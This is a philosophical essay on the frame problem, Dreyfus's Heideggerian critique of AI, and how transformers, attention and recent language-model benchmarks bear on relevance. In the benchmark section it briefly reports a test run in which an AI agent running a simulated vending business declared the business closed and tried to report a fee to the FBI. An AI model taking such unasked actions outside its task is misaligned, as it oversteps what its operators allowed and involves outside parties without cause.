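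Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of cognitivism, regarded the frame problem as a fundamental barrier to explaining how people form beliefs. He thought that, as in science, anything a person knows might bear on any question, so no one can decide in advance which facts to leave out. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast search doesn't solve it, because a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone must first think to look for that combination.

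The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that people miss consequences too, so a machine only needs to do about as well as they do. On this view, a robot could stop thinking after a while, or use rules of thumb about what to consider, and accept some mistakes. Wheeler (2008) gives a good reply in *Cognition in Context*. If the robot has to judge when to use a rule of thumb, that judgment depends on the context, and the problem returns. If it uses the rule in every context, the rule will leave some things out, but there is no reason to expect these to be the irrelevant ones. McDermott is still right that a machine only needs to match people, but people leave out roughly the right things, and nobody had explained how.

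### Small worlds and the regress of frames

Researchers in the early 1970s hoped to avoid the difficulty by starting small. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at MIT, controlled a simulated robot arm over a table of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could type an English command to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU worked out what "it" referred to, carried out the command and could later answer questions about why it had done so. This was far beyond any earlier program. Minsky and Papert proposed building understanding from many such "micro-worlds", each somewhat larger than the last.

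Dreyfus objected that a micro-world isn't a small piece of the human world. A user could tell SHRDLU that he owned certain blocks, and the program would then correctly answer which ones. But nothing in its world made owning different from any other property, because nobody there could buy, lend or steal a block. Simon made much the same criticism, that SHRDLU only checked whether a block had the tag "owned". To represent owning properly, a programmer would need to include money, promises, theft and families, and so would first have to describe much of the larger world. SHRDLU's methods did not scale up. Winograd came to share much of Dreyfus's view, and taught Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, urging designers to build tools that support people's work instead of trying to reproduce human understanding.

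Minsky also proposed storing knowledge in packages he called frames, a name unrelated to McCarthy and Hayes's problem. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and has slots for the guests, the presents and the cake, with default values for anything unmentioned. A program with this frame can infer that a kite in a story about a party is probably a present. Roger Schank's "scripts" did the same for eating in a restaurant, where the customer orders, eats, pays and leaves.

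A frame specifies what is relevant at a birthday party, but a program first has to recognise that it is dealing with a party. In 2007, Dreyfus asked how a computer with millions of frames could pick the one for birthdays over the one for restaurants, and so expect people to exchange presents, not money. It might use the cake as a clue, but restaurants serve cakes too, so the program needs another frame to determine when a cake is a sign of a party, and some way of recognising when that frame applies. Dreyfus called the result a "regress of contexts". He also noticed that the frames left out many ordinary facts. A program that understood the restaurant story ought to know that the waitress wore clothes and walked forwards, but Schank's program could not answer such questions unless somebody had put the facts in.

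Dreyfus used horse racing to make the same point about experts. Robert Crease (2019) recounts in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* that Minsky thought a robot could bet well if its program included the factors that bettors consider, such as a horse's age and record. Dreyfus replied that almost anything might matter in a particular race, including the horse's allergies or the jockey's mood. A programmer could add these factors, but the machine would then need a way to determine when they mattered. An experienced bettor doesn't go through a list of allergies before every race, but he sees at once that an allergy matters if he hears that the horse is allergic to a plant growing beside the track.

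The gambler William Benter tested something close to Minsky's idea with his own money. In 1994 he reported several profitable years of betting on Hong Kong horse races using a statistical model with a fixed list of factors, so such a list can evidently beat most human bettors. But his predictions improved when he combined the model's estimates with the public odds, which reflect whatever thousands of other people have noticed, including jockeys' moods. The model could work without a sense of relevance beyond its list partly because the odds supplied other people's judgments about what mattered.

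### Why Dreyfus thought people don't have the problem

Dreyfus thought that people never have to solve the frame problem, and that a Heideggerian account "shows why it doesn't occur" for them. A symbolic program starts with facts that have no significance and must add it. A carpenter is already in the middle of a job, so the loose nail stands out and she never has to consider the colour of the wall and reject it. Experience changes how things look to her the next time, rather than giving her more facts to search through, so fewer and fewer things call for thought.

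This describes skilled work well but doesn't fully explain it, and Dennett's essay contains the most serious objection. When Dennett makes himself a sandwich at midnight, he isn't aware of deciding that the plate will stay solid or that mayonnaise won't dissolve the knife. But he would have acted differently if somebody had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the knife too fragile to spread with, so something in him must be sensitive to such information. We can't find out what it is by describing how the evening felt to him, any more than we can learn how a magician saws a woman in half by watching from the audience. Dreyfus can say that the relevant things simply solicit the carpenter, but her brain still has to bring this about, and if a brain can, perhaps some machine can too.

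Wheeler, who is far more sympathetic to Heidegger than Dennett is, accepts this demand. He defines the frame problem as the problem of explaining how "non-magical systems" act in ways that fit the context. He argues that Dreyfus's answer will be incomplete until we know how a physical system could be in a situation in the required sense. Dreyfus, Wheeler and the roboticists they discuss proposed ways around the problem that rely on direct links between a body and its surroundings, as in Rodney Brooks's robots, or on the dynamics of the brain.

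Wheeler also divides the problem in two. The first part is acting flexibly on what matters within a context, as the carpenter does with the loose nail. The second is recognising that the context has changed, when there is no fixed list of contexts that might come next. Jack Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, gives the example of a man mending his fence who hears the dog barking for food, or the washing machine finishing, and realises that he should see to it, although the frame for fence-mending does not include laundry. The distinction is useful for judging machines that learn, because a system could be excellent within contexts and poor at changing between them.

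### What attention does with a sentence

Attention, the operation in a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others, weights tokens by relevance. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, since a trophy that is too big won't go into a suitcase. A language model that processes text from left to right can't determine this at "it", because "big" hasn't come yet. It can make the connection when it processes "big" and attends to the earlier tokens.

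For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. To find how much "big" should draw on "trophy", it multiplies each number in the query for "big" by the matching number in the key for "trophy", adds up the products and scales the total. The result is a score. Suppose, for illustration, that "trophy" scores 2, "suitcase" scores 1 and "because" scores 0, and leave out the other words. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

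weight = *e*^score ÷ (sum of *e*^score over all the tokens)

Since *e*² ≈ 7.389, *e*¹ ≈ 2.718 and *e*⁰ = 1, the sum is about 11.107, and the weights are:

| Token | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| trophy | 2 | 0.665 |
| suitcase | 1 | 0.245 |
| because | 0 | 0.090 |

The network multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results to the numbers for "big", which now carry a good deal of information about the trophy. If the last word were "small", its query would be different, and in a well-trained network "suitcase" would get the larger weight. A real model does this many times in each layer, with different queries and keys, and passes the results to the next layer.

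The attention calculation contains no rule about trophies and suitcases. Heman Shakeri, a Heideggerian critic of machine learning, grants in *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) that attention can pick out relevant features without an infinite regress of rules, although he denies that the network cares about what it picks out. He is right about the regress. Dreyfus's argument applies to rules whose use depends on the context, because each one needs a further rule to settle when to use it. A network does the same multiplication in every context, and the context enters as the numbers being multiplied.

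Attention still checks everything in the text it has been given. For a text of 1,000 tokens, comparing each token with itself and the earlier ones takes about 500,000 comparisons per round of attention. Computers do this fast enough for the network to avoid the fate of Dennett's third robot. But softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and in a long text the small weights add up. One relevant token with a score of 2 among 10,000 irrelevant ones with a score of 0 gets a weight of only 0.0007. It would need a score of about 12 to get 94% of the weight. So a network has to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply as the text gets longer.

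A trained network's knowledge that big things don't fit into small ones is in the weights of its connections. All the weights take part in processing every sentence, so the network never has to look this knowledge up. Fodor worried that a mind able to draw on anything it knows would have to search all of it. The network avoids that search, though it may still draw on the wrong knowledge.

### Whether training only moves the regress

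A critic can reply that the programmers have moved the problem from the program to the training. Somebody chose the texts and the quantity to minimise, and the people who wrote the texts had already left out most of what didn't matter, such as the fact that the waitress walked forwards.

All of this is true, but it isn't obviously an objection, because Dreyfus's own regress also ends with training. He thought that people recognise birthday parties because they grew up going to them among others who already knew what mattered. If training can end the regress for a child, a critic needs to identify a difference in the training or its results that explains why it can't do so for a network. There are plenty of candidates, such as the child's body and her desire for the cake, but they aren't part of the regress argument.

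In a passage of *Mind Over Machine* that Reynolds quotes, the Dreyfus brothers say that programs will be stuck with some version of the frame problem unless past experiences, stored in terms of what was salient, can directly affect how the current situation is organised. Training a network roughly meets this condition, because each text slightly changes the connection strengths, which determine what stands out in the next text. However, developers usually stop changing the strengths when they release a model. After that, most of what happens during a job affects the model only as more text to attend to, whereas a carpenter keeps learning as she works. If this difference matters, it should show up more in long tasks than in short ones.

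Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024, in *Machine Translation*) apply a similar argument to translation, one of Dreyfus's first targets. Their example is "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A system of hand-written rules that treats sentences one at a time may well translate "duck" as the bird. A statistical system can learn from a large collection of translated texts that, near "football", the word usually means the movement. Transformers use much more of the surrounding text. They conclude that the success of such systems puts Dreyfus's criticisms in question, at least if we judge by behaviour. The example is an illustration, not a test result, but machine translation is now good enough that few people would dispute their conclusion.

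### Tests of relevance

The trophy sentence comes from a test that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as an alternative to Turing's. The test uses pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, so a program can't succeed by always choosing the nearest noun. Levesque called each pair a Winograd schema, after Winograd, who had used one in his work on SHRDLU. He expected that a machine would need common-sense knowledge and reasoning to do well. At a competition in 2016, the best entry answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 45 percent for guessing.

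By 2019 a transformer with extra training on similar questions was getting 90 percent of the original set right. Its developers suspected that some questions could be answered from word associations, because one of the answers occurred more often with the crucial word. They collected about 44,000 new questions and used an algorithm to remove the ones with such clues. People scored 94 percent on the new set, and the best models of the time scored between 59 and 79 percent. GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent in 2023. Whatever explains the remaining gap, this result is very hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine without a world can't tell which facts about trophies bear on a sentence.

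Almost every word in a Winograd schema matters, so the test hardly measures the ability to ignore irrelevant information. Freda Shi and colleagues tested this ability in 2023. They took 100 school arithmetic problems that a model could solve and inserted an irrelevant sentence, making about 58,000 variants. In one, the question concerns Lucy's bank balance and the extra sentence gives Maria's rent. Of the problems the model had solved with basic prompts, it could consistently solve no more than 18 percent across all the kinds of irrelevant sentence. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information helped. In 2024 researchers at Apple added remarks to problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by about 17 for OpenAI's o1-preview,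 which was among the strongest.

These models plainly weren't responding to what mattered in the problem, but they may have been applying a sensible habit where it didn't fit. In school arithmetic nearly every number is there to be used, and a system that learned from thousands of such problems would learn to use them all. Children make the same mistake. In a French study from around 1980, teachers told 97 primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of these pupils, 76 combined the numbers and gave an age. In Wheeler's terms, the children and the models had learned what is relevant within a context but failed to detect that they had left it.

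Language models have more trouble finding what is relevant as texts get longer. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in texts of different lengths and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character had been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99 percent of the questions correctly with 1,000 tokens of text and 70 percent with 32,000. Ten of the twelve models fell below half of their short-text score at that length. Researchers at the company Chroma gave models either a whole chat history of about 113,000 tokens or only the 300 or so tokens that mattered. All of the models they tested did better with the short version, although the long one contained the same information. The models could use the relevant passage when it was given to them, so their weakness was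 in finding it.

Models have improved quickly at this as well. One test fills a text with several nearly identical requests and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. With eight such requests in a million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent in early 2026. Transformers have no fixed limit on this task that the frame problem would explain. Softmax makes the task harder as the text gets longer, but training can sharpen the attention scores.

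The frame problem was originally about acting, so the best tests are long jobs in which a system has to keep track of what its own actions have changed. In 2025 the company Andon Labs built such a test, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, more than the one person who tried it, but every model had runs that failed. In one, Claude assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, and failed when it tried to stock the machine. It then declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing fee to the FBI. Like Dennett's first robot, it had the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion about where things were. Andon Labs found no clear link between these failures and when the model's context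 became full, so a shortage of memory doesn't explain them.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a later version of the test, which lasts a simulated year, with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. The research organisation METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best model, that length rose from just under an hour in March 2025 to more than ten hours by February 2026, though with a very wide margin of error. A programmer who works on an unfamiliar system for ten hours has to decide repeatedly which files, error messages and side effects matter, and a model has to do the same without being given a list.

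These tests are strong evidence against the version of the performance claim that Dreyfus's regress would support. If systems without an involved human life could not select what is relevant, their success should have stopped at a small number of contexts. Instead, it has grown with more training, and the failures have become rarer and more scattered. Still, software engineering provides clear signs of success and failure, and much of it is on the internet to learn from. The tests are weaker evidence about contexts like the fence-mending one, where nobody has set a task and what matters is unrelated to what the agent was doing.

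### Reynolds's case for returning to Dreyfus

Reynolds argues that the frame problem has gone out of fashion even though no one has solved it. He criticizes predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and works to reduce the error, which supporters often present as an account of all cognition. Developers also train language models to reduce prediction error, but Reynolds mentions these models only in passing, granting that they arguably pass the Turing test.

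His main argument is about where ideas come from. Supporters of predictive processing usually say that the brain weighs hypotheses by something like Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

Bayes' rule determines how strongly to believe a hypothesis given some evidence, but it doesn't supply the hypothesis. Reynolds's example is "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which Sherlock Holmes sees a ventilator in a bedroom and thinks of a snake. Once Holmes has thought of the snake, Bayes' rule can compare it with the other suspects. The hard part is thinking of it when indefinitely many other things might have come to mind, and that requires a sense of what is relevant. Reynolds thinks this sense rests on bodily skills and on habits flexible enough to cope with new circumstances.

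According to predictive processing, the brain gives more weight to signals it expects to be reliable, a process called precision-weighting. Some supporters of the theory say that relevance is high precision. Reynolds objects that this renames relevance without explaining it, because we still need to know how the brain gives a high weight to the right thing when, for example, a kangaroo jumps into the road. He worries that precision-weighting becomes "a magic modulator".

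Defenders of learned models have a fairly good reply about hypotheses. A language model produces text token by token, so any hypothesis that can be put into words has some probability of appearing, even if nobody has listed it in advance. Training makes the ones that suit the case more likely. Holmes's snake is a poor test, because the story is in the training data. A better test is an unfamiliar fault in a program, where the model has to generate a possible cause and then check it. Models now do this routinely in long software tasks.

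Defenders of machine learning should agree with Reynolds about the shortcut. Defining relevance as a high attention weight would be just as empty, and there is evidence that attention weights are an unreliable guide to which words decided a network's output. But defenders can argue that training changes the whole network until it responds to the right things more often than not, and that anyone can measure how often. This claim could have turned out false, so it isn't true by definition.

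Reynolds said it was unsettled whether machines based on prediction could achieve flexible, context-sensitive problem-solving, and that we should stay agnostic until they did. Language models have come much closer to doing so since 2024, but their results don't show that people think by prediction, which was the claim he disputed.

They also leave Wheeler's question partly open. He asked how a physical system could be sensitive to context. Engineers have now built systems that are, but they didn't need to know how the finished network does it. We can describe each multiplication in the trophy example and still not know why the network scored "trophy" higher than "suitcase". Researchers can at least change parts of the network and observe the effects, which they couldn't do with the carpenter.

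## Acting without inner models

Dreyfus thought that skilled people avoid the frame problem because they use no representations while they are coping well, and so have none to search. He accepted that people sometimes use representations, for instance to plan a journey, but claimed that even planning rests on a more basic familiarity with the world, which is "not representational at all".

Dreyfus's claim is stronger than the claim that skilled agents don't need a detailed model of their surroundings, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent could lack such a model and still have a few inner states that stand for things. Much of the evidence in this debate supports the weaker claim but doesn't settle Dreyfus's.

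Catching a high ball is a skill that seems to need no detailed model. A fielder could estimate the ball's speed and angle, work out where it will land and run there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed an easier way. Suppose the ball travels towards her at horizontal speed *v* and lands after time *T*. Ignoring air resistance, its height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*). If she is standing at the landing point and looks up at the ball at an angle *α*, then:

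tan *α* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) ÷ *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* ÷ 2*v*

The tangent therefore grows at a steady rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball will go over her head, and if its growth slows down, the ball will drop in front of her. If she runs backwards or forwards to keep the rate steady, she will reach the right place without ever estimating where it is. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders in the 1990s and found them doing something very close to this.

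### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built machines on a similar principle in the 1980s. Shakey, the best-known earlier robot, took a picture, updated a symbolic model of the room, worked out a plan and carried it out. If somebody moved a box in the meantime, the model was wrong. Brooks wanted a robot that would keep checking its sensors instead, reasoning that "the best model of the world is the world itself".

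Rodney Brooks divided the control system into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. His first robot built this way, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors. The bottom layer made it halt or back away when something came close. The next layer sent it off in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third steered it towards distant places. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower one kept running. Allen had no plan, so it had nothing to revise if a person stepped in front of it as it crossed a room. The bottom layer moved it out of the way, and the third layer then steered it back on course.

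Jonathan Connell, one of Brooks's students, built a more ambitious robot called Herbert, which wandered around the laboratory's offices and collected soda cans from desks. One part of the system used a laser and a camera to find something shaped like a can, and drove the robot until it faced the can. That part sent no signal to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started the arm reaching when they stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore put a can in Herbert's hand, and it would grip the can and pull back its arm as if it had found the can itself. Herbert kept no record that a can was in front of it and relied on the stopped wheels instead.

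One useful test of whether a state is a representation is whether it keeps guiding the agent when the senses can't reach the thing it stands for. Herbert's broken beam does not pass this test. A determined cognitivist could still say that the beam represents a can, and represents it wrongly when somebody puts a finger there. That use of "represents" is less useful because it would also apply to a mousetrap and mice, so it would no longer distinguish cognitivism from its critics.

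Brooks was less opposed to representation than his reputation suggests. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020), a history of Brooks's paper of the same name, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected the representations used in traditional AI, and explicit representations of goals, but allowed "partial models of the world".

Dreyfus called Brooks's approach an important advance, but compared the robots to ants. They respond only to a few features that their designers chose, and nothing else can become relevant to them. In his view, they avoid the frame problem rather than solve it. This is true of Herbert, which collected cans and could not have responded to a fire in the building.

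Dreyfus's argument about Brooks's next project is weaker. In the 1990s Brooks and Dennett set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot that would eventually speak and handle objects. By 2007 Cog was in a museum. Dennett told Dreyfus that the project had been making slow progress and was short of graduate students. Dreyfus replied that the students wouldn't have left if there had been real progress. He blamed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's "first-step fallacy", the assumption that success at an easy version of a task is progress towards the hard one. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The fallacy is real, but projects lose students for many reasons, and one abandoned robot is little evidence of how far the approach could go.

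The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner released in 2002 by iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, is better evidence. The early models had no map. They cleaned by spiralling, following walls and changing direction when they bumped into something, and millions of people bought them. In 2015 the company added a Roomba that builds a map, which let it clean in rows and return to where it had stopped after recharging. Simple responses to the surroundings were enough to clean a floor eventually, but the robot couldn't detect which parts it had already covered, so it needed an internal record to keep track of them.

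### Pengi

In 1986 Dreyfus gave a talk at MIT's AI laboratory called "Why AI Researchers should study *Being and Time*". He traces a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman, who were students there, to the discussion that followed. The program plays an arcade game in which the player and hostile creatures kick blocks of ice at each other. *Pengi*, their paper about it, describes its activity as complex and "apparently planful" even though the program has no explicit model of the world.

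A conventional program would record that block 213 is at certain coordinates and that bee 23 is next to it. Agre wanted programs to pick things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. The lecture notes *Situated Activity* give examples such as "the-block-I'm-pushing" and "the-corridor-I'm-running-along". Different blocks can be "the-block-I'm-pushing" at different times, and the program treats them all alike. Agre called these deictic representations and intended them as a rough equivalent of Heidegger's ready-to-hand.

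This method also saves computation. A program applying the rule "if block *x* is between you and bee *y*, kick *x*" to 100 blocks and 5 bees might have to check 500 pairs. A rule about "the bee on the other side of this block" has no variables to fill, although the program's visual system still has to find the bee. The lecture notes also show how such rules can produce organised behaviour that nobody wrote down. One rule makes the player run when chased, and another makes it kick through any wall it runs into. Together they make the player alternate between running and kicking, although neither rule mentions repetition.

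Pengi changed Dreyfus's mind about Heidegger. He had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of things, namely equipment. He now thought that equipment in use is a solicitation, a situation's direct pull on a skilled agent to act, so a hammer lying in a drawer isn't ready-to-hand. When he leaves a room in the ordinary way, he doesn't experience the door as a door.

But he thought Agre had turned these solicitations back into objects with functions. When a block with the right function is close to the player, Pengi follows a rule to kick it. Pengi doesn't learn, and its programmers fixed in advance everything that could matter to it. The complaint about learning is much weaker now. In 2015 DeepMind reported a neural network that learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score, and reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Nobody told it which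 objects to respond to, but its designers still chose the games and defined what counted as success.

Pengi doesn't really act without representations. If the program wrongly registers a bee on the other side of a block, it will kick the block even though there is no bee to hit. The program therefore has an inner state that stands for a bee, can be wrong, and guides what the program does. Agre removed the general model but kept a small set of representations.

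### The rabbit's sense of smell

Dreyfus found a more promising account in the work of the neurobiologist Walter Freeman. Freeman's *The Physiology of Perception* (1991) describes experiments on the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. He and his colleagues attached a grid of 60 to 64 electrodes, half a millimetre apart, to the bulbs of rabbits and other animals. They then trained the animals to respond to particular smells, for example by licking in expectation of water.

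When an animal inhaled a familiar smell, activity across the whole olfactory bulb began to rise and fall together, between 20 and 90 times a second, and continued until the animal exhaled. The shape of this shared wave changed with every sniff, even when the smell was the same. The smell showed up in the spatial pattern of where the wave was strong and where it was weak. Each smell's pattern stayed the same as long as the animal's training did. If the experimenters changed the reward that went with a smell, its pattern changed strikingly.

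Freeman wanted to explain how an animal recognises a smell although the turbulent air in its nose reaches a different set of receptors each time. He proposed that when a smell comes with a reward, the connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, and these neurons form an assembly. Later, a signal to any part of the assembly spreads through all of it, and the assembly sets off the whole olfactory bulb. Hunger and fear make the neurons more sensitive, so the bulb's response also depends on the animal's state.

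He described the patterns as attractors, which are states or behaviours that a system settles into. The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its basin, as the sides of a bowl are for a ball that rolls to the bottom. A toy equation shows how this works. Let *x* be a single number that describes the state of the system, and let it change at the rate

*dx*/*dt* = *x* − *x*³

Any positive starting value moves towards 1 and any negative one towards −1. A system that starts at −0.1 therefore ends up at −1. Now suppose that learning adds a small constant:

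*dx*/*dt* = *x* − *x*³ + 0.2

The attractors move to about 1.09 and −0.88, and the boundary between their basins moves from 0 to about −0.21, so a system that starts at −0.1 now ends up at 1.09. Freeman's own model had many equations, and its attractors were irregular, or chaotic, patterns of activity that never came to rest. But one change could also shift all of them.

In one of Freeman's experiments, a rabbit learned to respond to the smell of sawdust and then to the smell of banana. When it smelled sawdust again, its pattern of brain activity for sawdust had changed. Freeman concluded that the activity reflects the animal's experience more than the stimulus. Dreyfus, with Freeman's support, drew a stronger conclusion. He held that a rabbit's brain responds directly to a carrot as something to eat, and that the pattern doesn't represent the carrot, its smell or what to do with it.

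The sawdust result counts against fixed representations, like entries at separate addresses in a computer's memory, but not against representations in general. A library could renumber all its books whenever it bought a new one and still have a catalogue. Ten years earlier, in *A Physiological Hypothesis of Perception*, Freeman (1981) had described similar bursts as representations, writing that the brain has the property of "making within itself representations of the outside world" and that these exist in transient bursts of energy. If the bursts do represent something, it is probably what the smell means to the rabbit and not its chemistry. They can misrepresent that meaning, as when a smell that used to mean water no longer does.

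Freeman's findings did not set the brain apart from neural networks either. In *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, Skarda and Freeman (1987) suggested that the brain may use mechanisms like those in the connectionist models of the time, the forerunners of deep learning. Training such a network on new examples also changes its response to old ones. Freeman thought that chaos might be the chief difference between a brain and an AI machine, but he demonstrated the chaos partly with equations run on an ordinary computer.

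In a footnote, Dreyfus adds something to Freeman's model that makes trouble for his own view. The rabbit has to learn how to reach the carrot as well as recognise it, and he suggests that it does so by temporal-difference learning, a kind of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of the reward still to come and corrects it by the error

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is any reward received at this step and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose that the estimate is 0.8 as the rabbit approaches, and that the carrot then gets stuck and the estimate falls to 0.2. With no reward yet and *γ* = 0.9, the error is 0.18 − 0.8 = −0.62. Dreyfus says that a sudden drop like this makes the brain switch to another attractor, and the rabbit might drag the carrot instead.

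He stresses that the rabbit needs no picture of its goal. That is true, but *V* is an estimate of something that hasn't happened yet, it can be too high or too low, and it guides what the rabbit does, so it is very hard to deny that it is a representation. Dreyfus could reply that *V* doesn't describe any object and so is nothing like the symbols of symbolic AI, but he claimed that coping involves no representations of any sort.

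Freeman and the computer scientist Robert Kozma also ran a version of the model, called KIV, on a robot. According to NASA's *If I Only Had a Brain*, an article from a programme that funded the work, the robot had the body and sensors of Sony's robot dog AIBO. It detected obstacles with a camera and infrared sensors, learned the best path to a goal from positive and negative reinforcement, and learned to ignore irrelevant signals. *Implementing reinforcement learning in the chaotic KIV model using mobile robot AIBO* (Kozma and Muthu 2004) also reports that the robot navigated among obstacles. This shows that Freeman's dynamics can control a body, but other robots could already do the same job by more conventional means. NASA also lists "memory/mapping" among the functions that KIV models, so KIV is a doubtful example of a machine without an inner model.

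Dreyfus thought that Freeman's work might be the basis of a real Heideggerian AI, and he hoped it would explain how people notice that the context has changed. On Freeman's account, the whole landscape of attractors collapses and forms again with each sniff, which might leave room for other familiar situations to exert a pull. Freeman's experiments on rabbits did not test this, since the experimenters decided which smells mattered. Dreyfus also cautioned that such a machine would need a model of a body and of needs very much like ours, and he saw no chance of anyone building one.

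### Representations tied to action

Michael Wheeler agrees with Dreyfus that a Heideggerian cognitive science is possible but thinks it should keep some representations, of the kind the philosopher Andy Clark called action-oriented. A robot could store a chair's position as coordinates in a plan of the room, which any other program could use for any purpose. Or it could store only that there is something to avoid slightly to its left. The second representation is action-oriented. It is partial, egocentric (it gives positions relative to the robot's body), and useful only for getting past the chair.

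In *Naturalizing Dasein and other (Alleged) Heresies*, Wheeler connects this with Heidegger's account of breakdown. A typist whose key sticks faces a problem specific to that task. Heidegger calls things in this condition un-ready-to-hand, and Wheeler thinks action-oriented representations may help people deal with them.

Engineers had already built robots that fit this description. Nicolas Franceschini's robot, based on the eye of a fly, recorded obstacles as directions to avoid. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, built in Brooks's laboratory, followed walls and stored each stretch as a landmark with a compass heading. It could use this chain of landmarks as a map, made up of things it could do, to find its way back to one of them.

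Wheeler prefers to explain smooth coping with mechanisms that have no representations, and his example is a robot whose control system came from simulated evolution. Inman Harvey and colleagues wanted it to approach a triangle and not a rectangle in changing light. The evolved robot used two light receptors. When it pointed at the triangle's sloping edge, the first receptor gave a low signal and the second a high one, and the robot drove straight ahead. Almost any other pair of signals made it turn on the spot. Sometimes an edge of the rectangle gave the same pair, and the robot set off towards it. As it got closer, the rectangle looked larger and the first signal rose, so the robot started turning again until it found the triangle. It corrected these mistakes by moving, without a stored picture of a triangle.

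Wheeler argues that the problem of relevance doesn't arise for such mechanisms, because they operate only when the right input is present. This seems right, but Dreyfus's criticism of Brooks applies equally here, since the robot would be useless in an arena with different shapes. Wheeler accepts this limit and claims to have explained only how a system responds to what matters within a context. He is less confident about how it changes context, but he suspects that this involves many parts of the brain continually altering one another's effects, an idea he also takes from Clark.

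Dreyfus rejected the compromise. He called Wheeler's approach a regression to the time before Brooks and argued that "all representational states are part of the problem". If a system has action-oriented representations, something has to select the ones that are relevant now, and the regress begins again. He also thought Wheeler had misread Heidegger, for whom even dealing with a stuck key takes place against a background of coping without representations.

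The regress argument is weaker against Wheeler than against Minsky's frames. The regress arises only if a separate process has to choose among stored representations. In Franceschini's robot, the sensors send the direction to avoid straight to the steering, so there is nothing to choose. A creature with many such mechanisms would need some way to coordinate them, but so would a creature with many attractors. Dreyfus's argument might show that a mind can't consist entirely of representations that have to be selected, but Wheeler never said that it did. Wheeler may well misread Heidegger, but his theory could still be a good account of how brains work.

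### From how coping feels to how it works

Dreyfus's remaining reason for excluding representations comes from experience. He describes skilled action as a steady flow in which the situation draws a person towards a better grip on it. From this he concludes that she needs neither a representation of her goal nor any problem-solving below the level of awareness. The argument seems to be:

1. People who are coping well don't experience themselves as using representations.
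2. If their brains were using representations, they would experience it.
3. So their brains are using none.

The first premise is plausible for much everyday activity but hard to check. Dreyfus himself says that observing our own hammering interferes with it, so the evidence has to come from memory. A 2010 experiment by Dobromir Dotov, Lin Nie and Anthony Chemero gives some indirect support. People steered an object on a screen with a computer mouse, and at some point the researchers made the mouse malfunction. While it worked, the small variations in people's hand movements had a statistical structure that the researchers took as a sign of hand and mouse working as one system. The structure weakened during the malfunction. The study supports Heidegger's distinction between smooth use and breakdown, but it doesn't show whether the brain was using representations in either condition.

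The second premise is false. Dennett's example of a magician whose trick the audience can't work out by watching suggests why, and experiments show it more directly. In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi had people reach for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm, which pushed their hands off course. Their movements curved at first and became nearly straight with practice. The researchers then switched off the push on some trials without warning, and people's hands curved the opposite way. This would not have happened if people had only stiffened their arms, so their brains were still compensating for the missing push.

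Here a skilled movement depends on an inner state that represents a force, can misrepresent it, and guides the arm, though nobody experiences the state as a representation. The state matched the direction and strength of one particular push and caused predictable errors when the push stopped. This counts against describing it as a retuning of the muscles that represents nothing, as a supporter of Dreyfus might.

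Experience is no better at revealing mechanisms that work without models. In 2010 Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found that many people who could catch a ball wrongly described how the angle of their gaze changes as they run. So a fielder's feeling that she "just knows" where to go is not evidence for or against Chapman's strategy.

Wheeler explains the gap with a distinction adapted from McDowell. Constitutive understanding concerns what a phenomenon is, such as what it is for a creature to be at home in its world. Enabling understanding concerns the causes that make it possible. Phenomenology supplies the first kind, from which scientists can learn what they have to explain but not what the mechanism is. Scientific findings can also affect phenomenological claims. If scientists opened the head of an apparently perceptive creature and found only uniform jelly, we would probably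 reconsider how much it perceived.

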